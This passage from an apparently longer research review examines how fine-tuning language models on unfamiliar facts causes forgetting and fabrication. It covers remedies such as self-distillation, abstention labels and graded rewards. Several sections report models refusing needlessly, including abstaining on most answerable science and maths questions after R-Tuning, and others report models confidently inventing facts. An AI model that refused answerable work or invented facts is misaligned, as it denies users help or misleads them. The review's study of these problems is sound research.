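All of these results come from full fine-tuning, but low-rank adapters don't seem to avoid the problem. In the same controlled setting, Kaplan and colleagues tried LoRA at several ranks, and held-out accuracy still ended at 84% or lower. Pletenev, Marina and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack into a LoRA Adapter*, taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct between 1 and 3,000 unfamiliar facts with a rank-1 adapter, the smallest possible. The model learned nearly all of them. But in a retest on about 21,000 questions, more facts had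 moved to a worse knowledge category than to a better one in almost every run, and scores on the TruthfulQA benchmark declined as the number of new facts grew.

Pletenev and colleagues got their best results by mixing in facts the model already knew. With ten unfamiliar facts, adding one known fact per unfamiliar fact cut their measure of lost knowledge from 0.245 to 0.181. But the mixture can slow learning. With 3,000 unfamiliar facts and ten known facts per unfamiliar fact, the model had learned only 48% of the unfamiliar facts after ten epochs.

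Unfamiliar facts aren't the only cause of forgetting either. In *Gradual Learning*, Li, Fu and colleagues (2024) trained LoRA adapters only on MaybeKnown facts, the category that had worked best for PaLM 2-S. Of the 34,426 facts that Qwen2-7B had known well, 3,192 (about 9%) fell to WeaklyKnown or Unknown. None fell that far when the untrained model was retested, so chance doesn't explain the drop. For LLaMA3-8B, the share was only about 1%. Long training also did some harm, with Qwen2-7B's test accuracy peaking at 33.0% and falling to 30.5% by the end of 25 epochs.

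### When one kind of fact is entirely new

In Gekhman and colleagues' mixed sets, each kind of question had the same share of unfamiliar examples. If half the set was unfamiliar, so were half the questions about birthplaces, half the questions about record labels, and so on. In real datasets, unfamiliar examples are often concentrated in a few kinds of question. A company might fine-tune a model on general questions the model can answer, plus a few hundred it can't answer about the release dates of the company's new products.

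Dang, Hu and colleagues studied this situation in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026), using invented people, each with a birth year, a death year, a university major and a university. This let them decide what the model knew instead of estimating it. They first trained Qwen2.5-1.5B further on short biographies of 2,000 people, reworded many times, and withheld 1,000 others. They could then use facts about half of the 2,000 as known training examples and facts about the other half as test questions.

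Their baseline model was fine-tuned for three epochs on known facts of all four types. They then trained four more models, and in each they replaced the examples of one type with facts about the hidden people. Dang and colleagues report the following accuracies:

| Type replaced with new facts | Same type, before | Same type, after | Real-world questions, after (19.9% before) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birth year | 54.9% | 25.2% | 17.9% |
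| Death year | 65.0% | 32.2% | 16.8% |
| Major | 51.9% | 24.4% | 16.5% |
| University | 44.2% | 17.9% | 14.3% |

Only a quarter of each training set was new to the model, yet accuracy on the affected type fell by more than half in every case. Accuracy on the other three types typically fell by only a point or two. It fell more than that on real-world questions from EntityQuestions, which concerned things the model knew at least partly. Dang and colleagues suggest that known examples in the training set protected the three untouched types, and that the real-world facts had no such protection.

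In a follow-up comparison, Dang and colleagues separated the share of new facts in the whole dataset from the share within one type. They replaced between 5% and 100% of one type's examples with new facts, and either kept or deleted the remaining known examples. Suppose there are 1,000 examples of each type and the replacement rate is 5%. One model is trained on 50 new birth years and 950 known ones, and the other on 50 new birth years and no known ones. New facts are less than 2% of the whole dataset in both cases. Accuracy declined slowly until new facts dominated the type if the known examples were kept, but it was already much lower at the smallest replacement rates if they were deleted.

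The overall share of unfamiliar examples is therefore a poor guide to the risk. A dataset that is 98% familiar can still do serious damage if the other 2% is all of one kind. However, deleting the known birth years also removes practice at recalling them, which would lower the model's accuracy even without any new facts. A run with no birth-year examples would show how much of the drop comes from the lost practice.

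The result also holds for real questions and for other models, including larger ones. With four kinds of real question from EntityQuestions, Qwen2.5-1.5B lost 37% of its correct answers on the affected kind. With the invented people, Llama-3.2-1B lost 50%, Qwen3-8B 81% and Qwen2.5-32B 74%. The two largest models were trained for a single epoch at a lower learning rate, so these figures don't show that larger models are more vulnerable, but there is no sign that size protects them.

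The damage after a single epoch is evidence against the idea that early stopping makes unfamiliar facts harmless. Qwen2.5-1.5B also lost 52% of its correct answers on the affected type after one epoch, about as much as after 20. One possible reason for the conflict is that the baseline model got only about half of its test facts right, so it answered them less reliably than PaLM 2-S answered its best-known ones. In Gekhman and colleagues' data, early stopping protected such facts less well. Training only on unfamiliar examples left MaybeKnown accuracy at 52.9% even at the best epoch, compared with 69.9% for training on MaybeKnown examples.

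Dang and colleagues also tested for damage to reasoning, using twelve tasks that require the model to recall a fact and then reason from it. They replaced the facts in the training examples for one task at a time. Accuracy on that task usually fell sharply. For example, accuracy at working out the tenth anniversary of a person's death fell from 68% to 9% when the training examples used new people. Accuracy on the other reasoning tasks hardly changed. Accuracy on direct questions fell by more than that on average, but it varied widely between models. On questions about people's majors, it was 29.7% in the baseline and ranged from 15.7% to 35.5% in the twelve altered models, so the average shouldn't be given much weight.

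Ending training with known facts can restore much of the lost accuracy. Dang and colleagues trained a model on new facts of all four types, then on a final batch of known facts that made up 20% of the data. Its accuracy on direct questions came close to that of a model trained only on known facts. Training on the same examples in shuffled order gave worse results. The final batch didn't include the test facts, so the model must still have had many of them stored.

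### What an accuracy score misses

Most of these experiments measure factual forgetting. Gekhman and colleagues explain that no model could learn the answers to their Unknown test questions from training, so every model got nearly all of them wrong. Differences between models therefore had to come from questions that PaLM 2-S could answer before fine-tuning. Kaplan and colleagues tested facts that the model already had, as did Dang and colleagues.

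The imitation argument is mainly about fabrication, which is a separate issue from accuracy. A third of the PaLM 2-S test questions were Unknown, and the training answers never included "I don't know". The half-and-half model answered every test question, so it was already fabricating on practically all of the Unknown ones at early stopping and could hardly fabricate more often after another 40 epochs.

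In one run, Gekhman and colleagues trained the model to abstain by replacing every unfamiliar answer in the half-and-half set with "I don't know". At early stopping, the model answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right. After 50 epochs it answered slightly fewer, 55.6%, with the same accuracy, so the usual decline almost disappeared. Replacing the answers reduced wrong answers at early stopping from 57% to about 22% of all test questions. It also reduced correct answers from 43% to about 36%, so the model declined to answer some questions it could have got right.

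Becker and colleagues counted refusals in a test with longer answers. They rewrote the same instruction data for Qwen3-4B-Base in three ways, so that the claims requiring knowledge were all familiar to the model, half familiar, or all unfamiliar. Each version had 1,777 ordinary answers and 302 refusals. They had each fine-tuned model write biographies of 500 people and checked the claims against Wikipedia.

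| Known share of the training claims | Refusals, out of 500 | Claims supported, when it answered | Total supported claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 214 | 51.8% | 2,679 |
| 50% | 13 | 39.5% | 4,268 |
| 0% | 4 | 39.1% | 3,680 |

The model trained on known claims was more accurate when it answered, but it differed more from the others in how often it declined to answer. All three models had seen the same number of refusals in training, but only the fully known version paired refusals with questions the model couldn't answer and confident claims with things it knew. This may be why only that model learned to refuse often. Accuracy was almost the same in the half-known and wholly unfamiliar versions, unlike the steady decline in the PaLM 2-S formula. The comparison isn't perfectly matched, because training answers averaged 16.5 claims in the fully known version and 12.6 in the wholly unfamiliar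 one.

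## Is the damage a learned habit or interference between facts?

Fine-tuning a model on the locations of obscure towns can make it forget where well-known ones are. Kaplan and colleagues compare three explanations that make different predictions about which facts a model will forget.

The habit explanation comes from the imitation argument. SFT rewards an answer to every question, including questions the model has no grounds to answer, so its answers gradually depend less on what it knows. On this view, all unfamiliar facts should do roughly the same harm, whatever their subject.

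The capacity explanation is that a network has limited storage, so new facts displace old ones. If this is right, the damage should grow with the number of new facts and spread evenly over the old ones.

The interference explanation is that a network stores facts about similar things in overlapping ways, so storing a new fact about one of them alters the facts about the others. If so, new facts about things unlike anything the model knows should do almost no damage.

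### Invented cities and random identifiers

To test these predictions, Kaplan and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen 2.5-1.5B on invented answers to one question, "Which country is X located in?" In some runs, X was a name such as Bergadena, built from pieces of real place names. In others, it was a random identifier such as Loc_fcfb46ee. They assigned each X a real country at random, and the number of new facts ranged from a thousand to a million.

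The model learned all the new facts in every run. With a million city-like names, its accuracy on held-out places it already knew fell 39 points below its peak, but with identifiers it fell by 0 to 4 points at every scale.

This is hard to explain by limited capacity, because a million identifiers need as much storage as a million names. It is also evidence against a general habit of careless answering, because the identifiers were just as unfamiliar as the names and the model learned to answer questions about them just as confidently.

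Changing the answers had little effect on the damage. When Kaplan and colleagues replaced the country names with invented names or random labels, training on a million city-like names still caused a drop of 38 to 41 points, and training on a million identifiers a drop of 4.

They also made names of intermediate similarity by replacing one or two tokens of each city-like name with pieces of identifiers. Before any fine-tuning, they measured the cosine similarity between the model's internal representations of each group and those of real cities. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. They then trained the model on 10,000 facts of each kind.

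| New subjects | Similarity to real cities | Points lost on known places |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 |
| City-like names, two tokens replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 |
| City-like names, one token replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 |
| City-like names | 0.71 | 10.3 |

The damage rises steadily with similarity, as the interference explanation predicts. But the spelling of a place name carries clues about its country, and Kaplan and colleagues assigned countries at random, so the city-like names may have taught the model to ignore those clues. Identifiers have no such clues. Replacing tokens removes both the clues and the similarity, so the graded experiment doesn't separate their effects.

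### How a new fact alters an old one

Kaplan and colleagues explain the role of similarity by treating the network as an associative memory. Each subject has a key k, which is the network's internal representation of it, and each possible answer has an output direction u. The memory is a matrix W, the sum of one product for every stored fact:

W = Σ u(answer) k(subject)ᵀ

The network answers a question about a subject by giving each candidate answer the score u(candidate)ᵀ W k(subject) and picking the one with the highest score. Suppose W contains only the fact that Milan is in Italy, every vector has length 1, and the directions for different countries are perpendicular. For Milan, Italy then scores 1 and Greece scores 0.

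A training step on "Bergadena is in Greece" adds another product to the memory:

ΔW = η (u(Greece) − ū) k(Bergadena)ᵀ

Here η is the learning rate, and ū is the average of the answer directions, weighted by the model's current probability for each answer. As the model's probability for Greece approaches 1, ū approaches u(Greece) and the update approaches zero. This would explain why the damage levels off once the model has learned the new facts.

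The update also changes the score of Greece for Milan, by

η × u(Greece)ᵀ(u(Greece) − ū) × k(Bergadena)ᵀk(Milan)

Milan enters the expression only through the last factor, the overlap between the two keys. If η is 0.1, the middle factor is about 1, and the overlap is 0.7, then each step raises Greece's score for Milan by 0.07. After fifteen steps, Greece scores 1.05 and the model places Milan in Greece. With an overlap of 0.05, the same error would take more than 200 steps.

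Real training sets contain cities from many countries, whose effects on Milan partly cancel. The total therefore grows more slowly, like a random walk. Kaplan and colleagues arrive at an approximate formula for the probability of forgetting a fact:

P(forget) ≈ g(m / (η√(S/d)))

The margin m is the correct answer's lead over its closest rival before fine-tuning. S is the sum of the squared overlaps between the old key and each new key, d is the number of dimensions, and g is a decreasing function. Facts with a small margin are easier to lose, which fits the larger losses on MaybeKnown questions.

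The derivation assumes, among other things, that no two new facts share an answer, but thousands of the invented cities shared each country. Kaplan and colleagues therefore use the formula only to predict which conditions cause more forgetting. Even so, it gets one comparison wrong if the similarities in the table are used as the overlaps. S would be at least 200,000 for a million identifiers and about 5,000 for ten thousand city-like names. The identifiers should therefore do more damage, but they caused a drop of 4 points, compared with 10 for the names.

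### A collapse that reverses itself

Part of the answer may be that all keys share some of the similarity, and that this shared part has a different effect from the rest. In some experiments, the model loses old facts before it has learned the new ones, which supports this explanation.

In *How do language models learn facts?* (2025), Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues trained a small network with 44 million weights on biographies of 64,000 invented people, then fine-tuned it on new people. Recall of the original people collapsed in the first few hundred steps, before the network had learned much about the new ones. Mixing in the old biographies only partly helped. Further training on people who had been rare in the original data caused no such collapse, and raised accuracy on them from about 50% to nearly 70%.

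Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) found in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* that such a collapse can reverse without further training on the old facts. In their account, each key has a part it shares with all the others and a part of its own. Suppose a model knows the locations of European and Asian cities and is then trained on new cities that are all in Asia. The first training steps favour Asian answers and act through the shared part of the keys, so they also push the model towards Asian answers for European cities such as Milan, and it appears to have forgotten where those cities are.

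The recovery depends on normalisation, which rescales each internal state to a fixed length. A large shared shift therefore shrinks the part of the state that is specific to each city. At first this reduces the loss, because the specific parts for the new cities lead to wrong answers. Once training has corrected those parts, shrinking them increases the loss, so training reduces the shift and the model again places Milan in Italy. Meanwhile, city-specific changes continue to accumulate, and recall of the old facts then declines slowly and more permanently.

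Palit and colleagues reproduced this sequence in a two-layer network. The collapse and recovery disappeared when the keys shared too little or when the new answers covered the whole range of possible answers. Without normalisation, the old facts collapsed and never recovered. Subtracting the shared shift eliminated the collapse in transformers trained on invented biographies (transformers are the standard design for language models). In a pretrained language model, removing a single direction from each weight update restored old facts.

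This could explain why Kaplan and colleagues' identifiers were so harmless. The new answers are spread fairly evenly over countries, so effects through the part that all keys share should mostly cancel out. Only similarity beyond that shared part would do lasting damage, and identifiers probably have little such similarity.

Palit and colleagues' results also make a single accuracy score hard to interpret. If a developer fine-tunes a model on new facts whose answers are all of one kind and tests it during the collapse, the model will seem to have lost facts that are still in its weights.

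### Remedies that test the explanation

Kaplan and colleagues' main remedy is self-distillation. They first train the model for one epoch on known facts only, so that it learns the question format, and keep a frozen copy as a "teacher". They then train on known and unfamiliar facts together, and add a penalty to the loss:

total loss = next-token loss + λ × KL(teacher, student)

The KL divergence measures how far the student's token probabilities differ from the teacher's on the same training examples. Its weight, λ, was 1 in the main experiment. With self-distillation, accuracy on held-out known facts ended about 2 points below its peak, compared with 15 points for standard SFT, and the model still learned nearly all the new facts.

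The other main remedy is to freeze some of the weights. A transformer contains attention layers, which move information between tokens, and feed-forward layers, which process each token separately and seem to hold much of the model's factual knowledge. These are the results for the 1.5-billion-weight model:

| Training method | New facts learned | Held-out known facts answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
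| Standard SFT | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| Penalty for moving the weights away from an earlier snapshot | 94.9% | 80.9% |
| Self-distillation | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Feed-forward layers only | 94.1% | 78.2% |
| Attention layers only | 1.0% | 93.1% |
| Standard SFT on known facts only | – | 95.8% |

The choice of layers to train seems to matter mainly because it limits how many new facts the model learns. Training only the attention layers taught the model the format but almost none of the new facts, which suits developers who don't want it to learn them. Kaplan and colleagues also tried training only parts of the feed-forward layers. In one case the model learned 9% of the new facts and kept 92% of the old ones, and in another it learned 24% and kept 88%. In the models with 7 and 8 billion weights, training all of the attention weights was not restrictive enough, so they had to train a single component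 of the attention layers to get the same protection for old facts.

Self-distillation is more informative about the cause, because it protects old facts while the model learns new ones. Kaplan and colleagues tracked how far the model's internal representations of known places moved during training on 10,000 city-like names. Standard SFT moved them by about 11%, measured as one minus the cosine similarity. Self-distillation kept the movement to about 5%, as did training on identifiers. Under standard SFT, the known places also moved relative to one another, which suggests interference with specific places in addition to any shift they all shared.

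Penalizing changes in only a few probabilities worked almost as well. When the penalty covered just the teacher's 76 most probable tokens at each position, the model lost about 3 points. With 76 random tokens, it lost about 10, as in standard SFT. In the associative-memory account, the damage consists of changes to the scores of plausible answers, so penalizing those changes prevents it directly. A penalty on the size of weight changes doesn't depend on whether an update affects Milan.

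But self-distillation should also help if the damage is a learned habit. The teacher has seen only known facts, so it should still be unsure about Bergadena, and the penalty discourages the student from becoming much more confident than its teacher. The comparison between names and identifiers is better evidence for interference.

Both remedies also worked on the Alpaca instruction data. Accuracy on held-out facts ended 7.4 points below its peak after standard SFT, 1.7 points below after self-distillation and 0.9 points below after attention-only training. The test had 229 questions, so one question changes accuracy by about 0.4 points. A judge model preferred the base model's answers to the reference answers 38.8% of the time, compared with 50.5% after standard SFT, 52.3% after self-distillation and 47.2% after attention-only training. Repeated runs varied by one or two points, so self-distillation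 doesn't obviously reduce answer quality, while attention-only training may reduce it a little.

### Attention to the name

Dang and colleagues looked for the cause in how the model processes the question. A model needs the name to answer "What major did Darreus Hsiao study?", so they measured how much its middle and later layers attended to the name when it began its answer. Models trained on unfamiliar facts attended to the name less than the baseline trained on known facts, and this attention declined along with accuracy. If a model relies less on the name and more on the rest of the question, it will tend to give an answer that fits the question but not the person.

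Zucchet and colleagues had considered the same idea and mostly ruled it out. Attention patterns in their network stayed "remarkably stable" during fine-tuning, and they reproduced the loss of old facts in a toy network with no attention layers. The two results may be compatible, because Dang and colleagues compared their models with one whose attention to names had increased during training on known facts. Part of the decline they report could therefore reflect that increase rather than a drop in their own models.

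Dang and colleagues also tried to show that the change in attention causes the errors, by adding a penalty that kept the outputs of the attention layers close to their values before training. Accuracy improved substantially on the affected type of fact and on real-world questions. But attention to the names in the real-world questions fell further under the penalty, so restored attention can't explain the improvement on those questions. The penalty also limits what the layers pass on, and may work for much the same reason as self-distillation.

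Dang and colleagues' remedy, KnownPatch, is the final batch of known facts that restored most of the lost accuracy in their experiment. A batch of 5% of the data gave better results than the same examples in shuffled order. KnownPatch also helped with types of fact missing from the batch. When the batch contained no birth years, for example, the model still recovered many of the birth years it had known. Attention to names also rose, as Dang and colleagues expected, but undoing a shared shift of the kind Palit and colleagues describe could have a similar effect.

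The errors spread between questions with similar wording, even if their meanings differ. Dang and colleagues trained models on a reasoning task about unfamiliar people, such as whether someone's birth year is an odd number, and tested them on variants about familiar people. Performance fell by 16.6% on variants with similar wording but a different meaning, such as whether the birth year is even, and by only 6.7% on variants with the same meaning but very different wording. Similar wording probably produces similar internal representations, so this fits the interference explanation, although here the whole question is similar, not only the name.

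### When one text leaks into other answers

Training on a single odd text can change a model's answers to unrelated questions. For *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025) wrote 1,320 short texts with the help of Gemini 1.5 Pro, each built around one of twelve keywords for colours, places, jobs or foods. One text about hurricanes ends with the claim that people most often associate joy with the colour vermilion. After training on it, the model also described sand, human skin and polluted water as vermilion.

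Sun and colleagues call this effect priming. They measured it by dividing the keyword's probability after training by its probability before, averaged over unrelated prompts on the same theme. They tested each text in a separate experiment, inserting it into 20 to 40 consecutive batches of ordinary training data. Priming was common when the keyword's probability in its text was below about one in a thousand before training, and rare above that. The pattern appeared after only three presentations when they were spread out. The vermilion text had much less effect on prompts about countries or jobs than on prompts about colours.

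Interference can explain why a model names vermilion as the colour of polluted water, because prompts that ask for a colour have something in common and an update to one may affect the others. A habit of guessing might lead the model to name a colour, but it wouldn't explain why it names that one.

The size of the update could also explain why surprising words leak more, since the model has to change more to learn them. Sun and colleagues found that priming increased with memorisation of the text in PaLM 2, but not in Llama or Gemma, and they say they do not yet understand the mechanism.

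They did find two ways to reduce priming. Rewriting the text with intermediate steps that make the keyword less surprising cut priming by a median of 75% in PaLM 2 and 50% in the other two models. Discarding the largest 8% of the weight updates cut priming by a median of 96% in PaLM 2, while the model still retained most of the text.

### Does interference refute the habit explanation?

Kaplan and colleagues found that training a model on a million unfamiliar identifiers hardly affected its recall of facts about real places. This is good evidence against one version of the habit explanation, in which unfamiliar examples make a model less reliable on every subject.

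But Schulman and Goldberg's argument is about questions the model can't answer. A model that imitates a well-informed author should still answer that Milan is in Italy, because it has learned this fact and the author would give the same answer. An experiment that scores the model only on facts it has already learned therefore can't refute their argument.

Models might also have learned a habit from the identifiers that the test did not detect. A model trained on a million of them could have learned to name a country for any new identifier, or for any unfamiliar place, and still answer correctly about Milan. To find out, researchers would have to ask about places absent from both pretraining and fine-tuning, and compare how often differently trained models abstain. They would also need to include some examples of abstention in the training data.

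Before any fine-tuning, Zucchet and colleagues tested their network on questions about people who were not in its training data. As soon as the network began to learn facts about individuals, it became more confident in wrong answers about these unfamiliar people than an ideal imitator would be, though less confident than it was about people in the training data. Some fabrication may therefore come from the way networks store facts, perhaps because a new name resembles names from training.

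Fine-tuning still seems to affect whether a model admits ignorance. Becker and colleagues removed from ordinary instruction data the claims that Qwen3-4B-Base couldn't consistently recall. After fine-tuning on the edited data, the model refused 252 of 500 requests for biographies, compared with 4 after standard SFT. The model that rewrote the data could replace an answer with a refusal if too little of the answer remained, so part of the increase may come from extra examples of refusing. But the gap was about as large in their controlled comparison, where every training set had the same number of refusals. The habit explanation predicts this gap, and interference between stored facts doesn't obviously explain it.

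## What does a model say when a question lies beyond its knowledge?

Tests of factual forgetting use questions that a model could once answer. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) studied questions beyond a model's knowledge in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, changing only the answers attached to unfamiliar training examples. They found that a fine-tuned model responds to new unfamiliar questions with the kind of answer it was trained to give to earlier ones. It makes up a fact if those answers were confident facts and abstains if they were "I don't know".

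### The blind guess

A model is slow to learn individual unfamiliar answers, but it can lower its loss on all of them at once by learning what they tend to look like. Kang and colleagues call the best response of this sort an intelligent "blind guess" and define it as

P_unf = argmin over P of Σᵢ L(P, sᵢ)

The sum covers only the unfamiliar examples. L is the loss, and sᵢ is the training signal for example i (a target answer in SFT, a reward function in reinforcement learning). P is a single distribution over responses used for every example, so it can't depend on the question.

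In SFT, the loss on unfamiliar questions is lowest when the model gives each response a probability equal to its share of the answers to those questions. Suppose the answers to a set of unfamiliar multiple-choice questions are half B and half C. A model that gives each of the four letters a probability of ¼ has an average loss of 1.39. If it splits its probability evenly between B and C instead, the loss falls to 0.69, even though the model has learned nothing more about any of the questions.

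The definition can't be literally true for open questions, because a response that didn't depend on the question at all might be a person's name when the question calls for a date. A real model presumably still gives the right type of answer and guesses within that type, as the imitator in the earlier example did when it named a likely country for an obscure painter.

### Where the "I don't know" labels go

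Kang and colleagues tested the idea on Llama 2 7B, a Meta model from 2023, using LoRA adapters. Their first test used MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice exam questions. Half the training questions were familiar, with answers spread evenly over A, B, C and D. The other half were unfamiliar, with answers also spread evenly in one training set, and half B and half C in another.

On familiar test questions, both models favoured the correct letter. As the questions became less familiar, the first model's probabilities approached ¼ for each letter, and the second's approached ½ for B and ½ for C. This shows that the second model was copying the answers from only some of its training examples. If it had fallen back on the frequencies in the whole training set, it would have given B and C 37.5% each and A and D 12.5% each.

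The second test used quiz questions from TriviaQA. Kang and colleagues asked the untrained model each question twelve times and counted it as unfamiliar if more than six answers were wrong. This is looser than SliCK's Unknown category, since the model might have been right five times out of twelve. They then compared three training sets:

| Labels in the training set | Response to unfamiliar test questions |
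|---|---|
| True answers throughout | Mostly wrong answers |
| "I don't know" on the unfamiliar questions | Mostly "I don't know" |
| The same number of "I don't know" labels, placed at random | A mixture, much the same as for familiar questions |

The set with randomly placed labels is the matched control, because "I don't know" appears in it as often as in the set that labels unfamiliar questions. A model that learned only how often to abstain would behave the same after training on either set. Only the model trained with labels on the unfamiliar questions abstained more as questions became less familiar. It must have had some internal signal of its own ignorance, and it learned to act on that signal from where the labels were placed. Becker and colleagues' refusal counts fit this explanation well, since they varied widely even though every training set had the same number of refusals.

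The habit of answering or abstaining therefore comes from a part of the data that developers can identify and relabel. That part was half of the examples in the MMLU test, compared with about a fifth of the claims in Becker and colleagues' ordinary instruction data. The experiments don't show how small the part can be before the effect fades.

The habit might spread through interference. If unfamiliar names have similar internal representations, training a model to answer confidently about one will make it more likely to answer confidently about the others. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) describes a related effect, in which fine-tuning steadily raised a model's probability of giving an answer that belonged to a different training question.

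The direct evidence is still narrow. Kang and colleagues used one small, now old model, and they note that their account covers entirely unfamiliar questions, while many real questions are partly familiar. Most later work on abstention uses Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, both from 2024. Current frontier models store far more facts and often reason before they answer, which may make them better at identifying questions they can't answer, so the placement experiment needs repeating on them.

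### When guessing pays

In reinforcement learning, the blind guess is whatever response earns the highest average reward on unfamiliar questions. Kang and colleagues compared two reward schemes. Both gave +2 for a correct answer and −3 for a wrong one, but one gave −3 for abstaining and the other gave 0. If the model's answer has a probability p of being right, answering earns on average

2p − 3(1 − p) = 5p − 3

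This is never below −3, so under the first scheme the model should always guess. Under the second it should answer only if 5p − 3 is above zero, which means a confidence above 60%. A random choice among four letters has a 25% chance of being right and earns −1.75 on average, which is better than −3 and worse than 0. (The second scheme is the confidence threshold that Kalai and colleagues propose for benchmarks, set at 60% and with every score doubled.)

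The trained models behaved as the arithmetic predicts. On unfamiliar questions, the model trained with the first scheme guessed and the one trained with the second abstained. On familiar questions, both favoured the correct answer. Before the reinforcement learning, Kang and colleagues had used SFT to make the models abstain about half the time on MMLU and 40% of the time on TriviaQA. This gave the reinforcement learning some abstentions to reward, as Goldberg had recommended.

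### Reward models guess too

The reward model that scores answers during reinforcement learning is also a language model with gaps in its knowledge. Kang and colleagues trained reward models to output 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. When all the unfamiliar training examples were correct answers, the models gave high scores to unfamiliar answers in general, including wrong ones. When all of them were wrong answers, the models gave unfamiliar answers low scores.

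A reward model that scores each fact in a biography can make two kinds of error, with different consequences. If it accepts an invented birthplace, reinforcement learning teaches the language model to invent more. If it rejects a true birthplace, the language model learns to leave such details out, which makes its biographies less informative but not false.

To avoid overestimates, Kang and colleagues trained a "conservative" reward model on text written by Llama 2 7B. They trained their standard reward model on text from GPT-3.5. An automated fact-checker labelled both sets, with +2 for each true claim and −3 for each false one. The conservative reward model was built from the same Llama model that wrote its training text, so it had the same gaps in knowledge. Llama's claims in those gaps were usually false, so their labels were low. GPT-3.5's text is more often right where Llama has gaps.

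| Training of the writer | True facts, biographies | True facts, film and book plots |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 47% | 45% |
| Reinforcement learning, standard reward model | 53% | 54% |
| Reinforcement learning, conservative reward model | 64% | 80% |

The conservative reward model led to far fewer false facts and about as many true ones. Asked about *Sam and Friends*, an early television puppet show, the SFT model described a small yellow dog who lives with a boy called Jimmy. The model trained with conservative rewards called it a series of short films featuring puppets, which is vaguer but nearly right. Some of the gain may have come from the fact that the conservative reward model was both trained on Llama's writing and used to score it, while the standard one was trained on another author's writing before scoring Llama's.

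### Abstention labels and needless refusals

If the labels on unfamiliar examples control what a model does, changing them is an obvious remedy. In *R-Tuning*, Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) asked a model each training question once and split the questions by whether the model answered correctly. They kept the true answer in both groups, but added "I am sure" to the examples the model got right and "I am unsure" to the others. They also tried replacing the answer with an expression of uncertainty.

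R-Tuning worked well on questions that nobody should answer, such as those with a false premise. On the unanswerable part of the SelfAware benchmark, LLaMA-7B refused 95% of questions after R-Tuning and 35% after ordinary fine-tuning, even though the ordinarily fine-tuned model was given the option to refuse in its prompt. But a model that refused everything would score 100% on this test, so the test doesn't measure whether a model also refuses questions it could answer.

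In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B on Natural Questions with a version of R-Tuning that relabels uncertain questions "I don't know". On those questions, wrong answers fell from 55% to 18% and correct answers from 39% to 25%. On ARC-Challenge, which consists of multiple-choice science questions, the model answered 82% correctly before training. After R-Tuning, it abstained on 88% and got 10% right. Plain SFT on the same training questions left its science accuracy at 78%, so most of those refusals were needless.

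Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) report an even more dramatic result in *TruthRL*, where a model trained in a similar way abstained on 91% of school maths problems. The original model had solved 83% of these problems, but plain SFT alone cut its accuracy to 16%, probably because training on short answers stopped the model from working through the steps. Many of the refusals may therefore have replaced wrong answers.

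One cause of needless refusal is that the labels sort questions into known and unknown, though a model's knowledge varies by degree. If a model answers fairly reliably about one town's location and slightly less reliably about another's, R-Tuning may label the first with its location and the second with "I don't know". *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice* (2024) traces over-refusal partly to such conflicts, where examples with similar internal representations get opposite labels.

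Training a model to offer guesses labeled as guesses can reduce how often it refuses questions it could partly answer. *Out of Sight, Not Out of Clues* (2026) tested Qwen3-VL-2B, a small model that answers questions about videos, on questions where the video gives only partial clues. After ordinary refusal training, the model refused 84.6% of these questions. When some training examples showed it how to offer a labeled guess, it refused 47.1% of them, and it still refused over 92% of the unanswerable questions. The uncertainty here comes from the video rather than from gaps in the model's memory, so the result may not carry over directly to questions beyond a model's knowledge.

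Models can also abstain in response to the wrong cue. In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), half the training prompts told the model to answer "I don't know" to unanswerable questions. When the test prompts left out this instruction, the model never abstained correctly. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) found that, even without training, adding an "Unknown" option to true-or-false questions cut accuracy by about 20 points, because models chose it for questions they had previously answered correctly. Replacing "Unknown" with random unrelated words had a similar effect. A high abstention rate is therefore weak evidence that a model recognises what it doesn't know, unless the test also includes questions it can answer.

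### Can reinforcement learning do better?

Reinforcement learning that rewards only correct answers reduces abstention, as Kang's reward arithmetic predicts. Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, trained four models on competition maths this way. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 30% of a set of unanswerable word problems before the training and 8% afterwards.

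They reversed this by making 10% of the training problems unanswerable and rewarding only "I don't know" on those. For instance, a problem about subsets of the numbers from 1 to 2015 became one about subsets of "some positive integers". The refusal rate rose to 85% on the word problems and 99% on SelfAware's factual questions. Accuracy on grade-school maths was 85%, compared with 90% after training without the unanswerable problems. Ten percent was enough for this model, but a 1.5-billion-weight maths model needed 30%. However, a model may learn to detect questions with missing information, which nobody could answer, without learning to recognise gaps in its own memory.

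Wei and colleagues targeted those gaps with a reward of +1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for an error. They used GRPO, which compares each response with others the model gives to the same question. If one response abstains and another is wrong, a right-or-wrong reward scores them equally and the model learns nothing from the pair. The three-way reward favours the abstention. These are averages over four factual benchmarks for Llama 3.1 8B, without documents to consult:

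| Training | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| SFT on the true answers | 24.8% | 75.2% | 0% |
| R-Tuning | 19.9% | 33.5% | 46.6% |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% |
| Three-way reward | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |

SFT on true answers eliminated abstention and increased errors by 22 points, the fabrication that the imitation argument predicts. The model trained with the three-way reward abstained about as often as the one trained with R-Tuning but gave many more correct answers.

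The size of the abstention reward sets the confidence at which answering pays. *TIAR* (2026) works out that with rewards of +1, 0 and −1, answering earns 2p − 1 on average, so the break-even point is 50%. If abstaining earns a instead of 0, the break-even point becomes (1 + a)/2. Wei and colleagues tried three values on CRAG, one of the four benchmarks, this time with documents supplied:

| Reward for abstaining | Break-even confidence | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
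|---|---|---|---|---|
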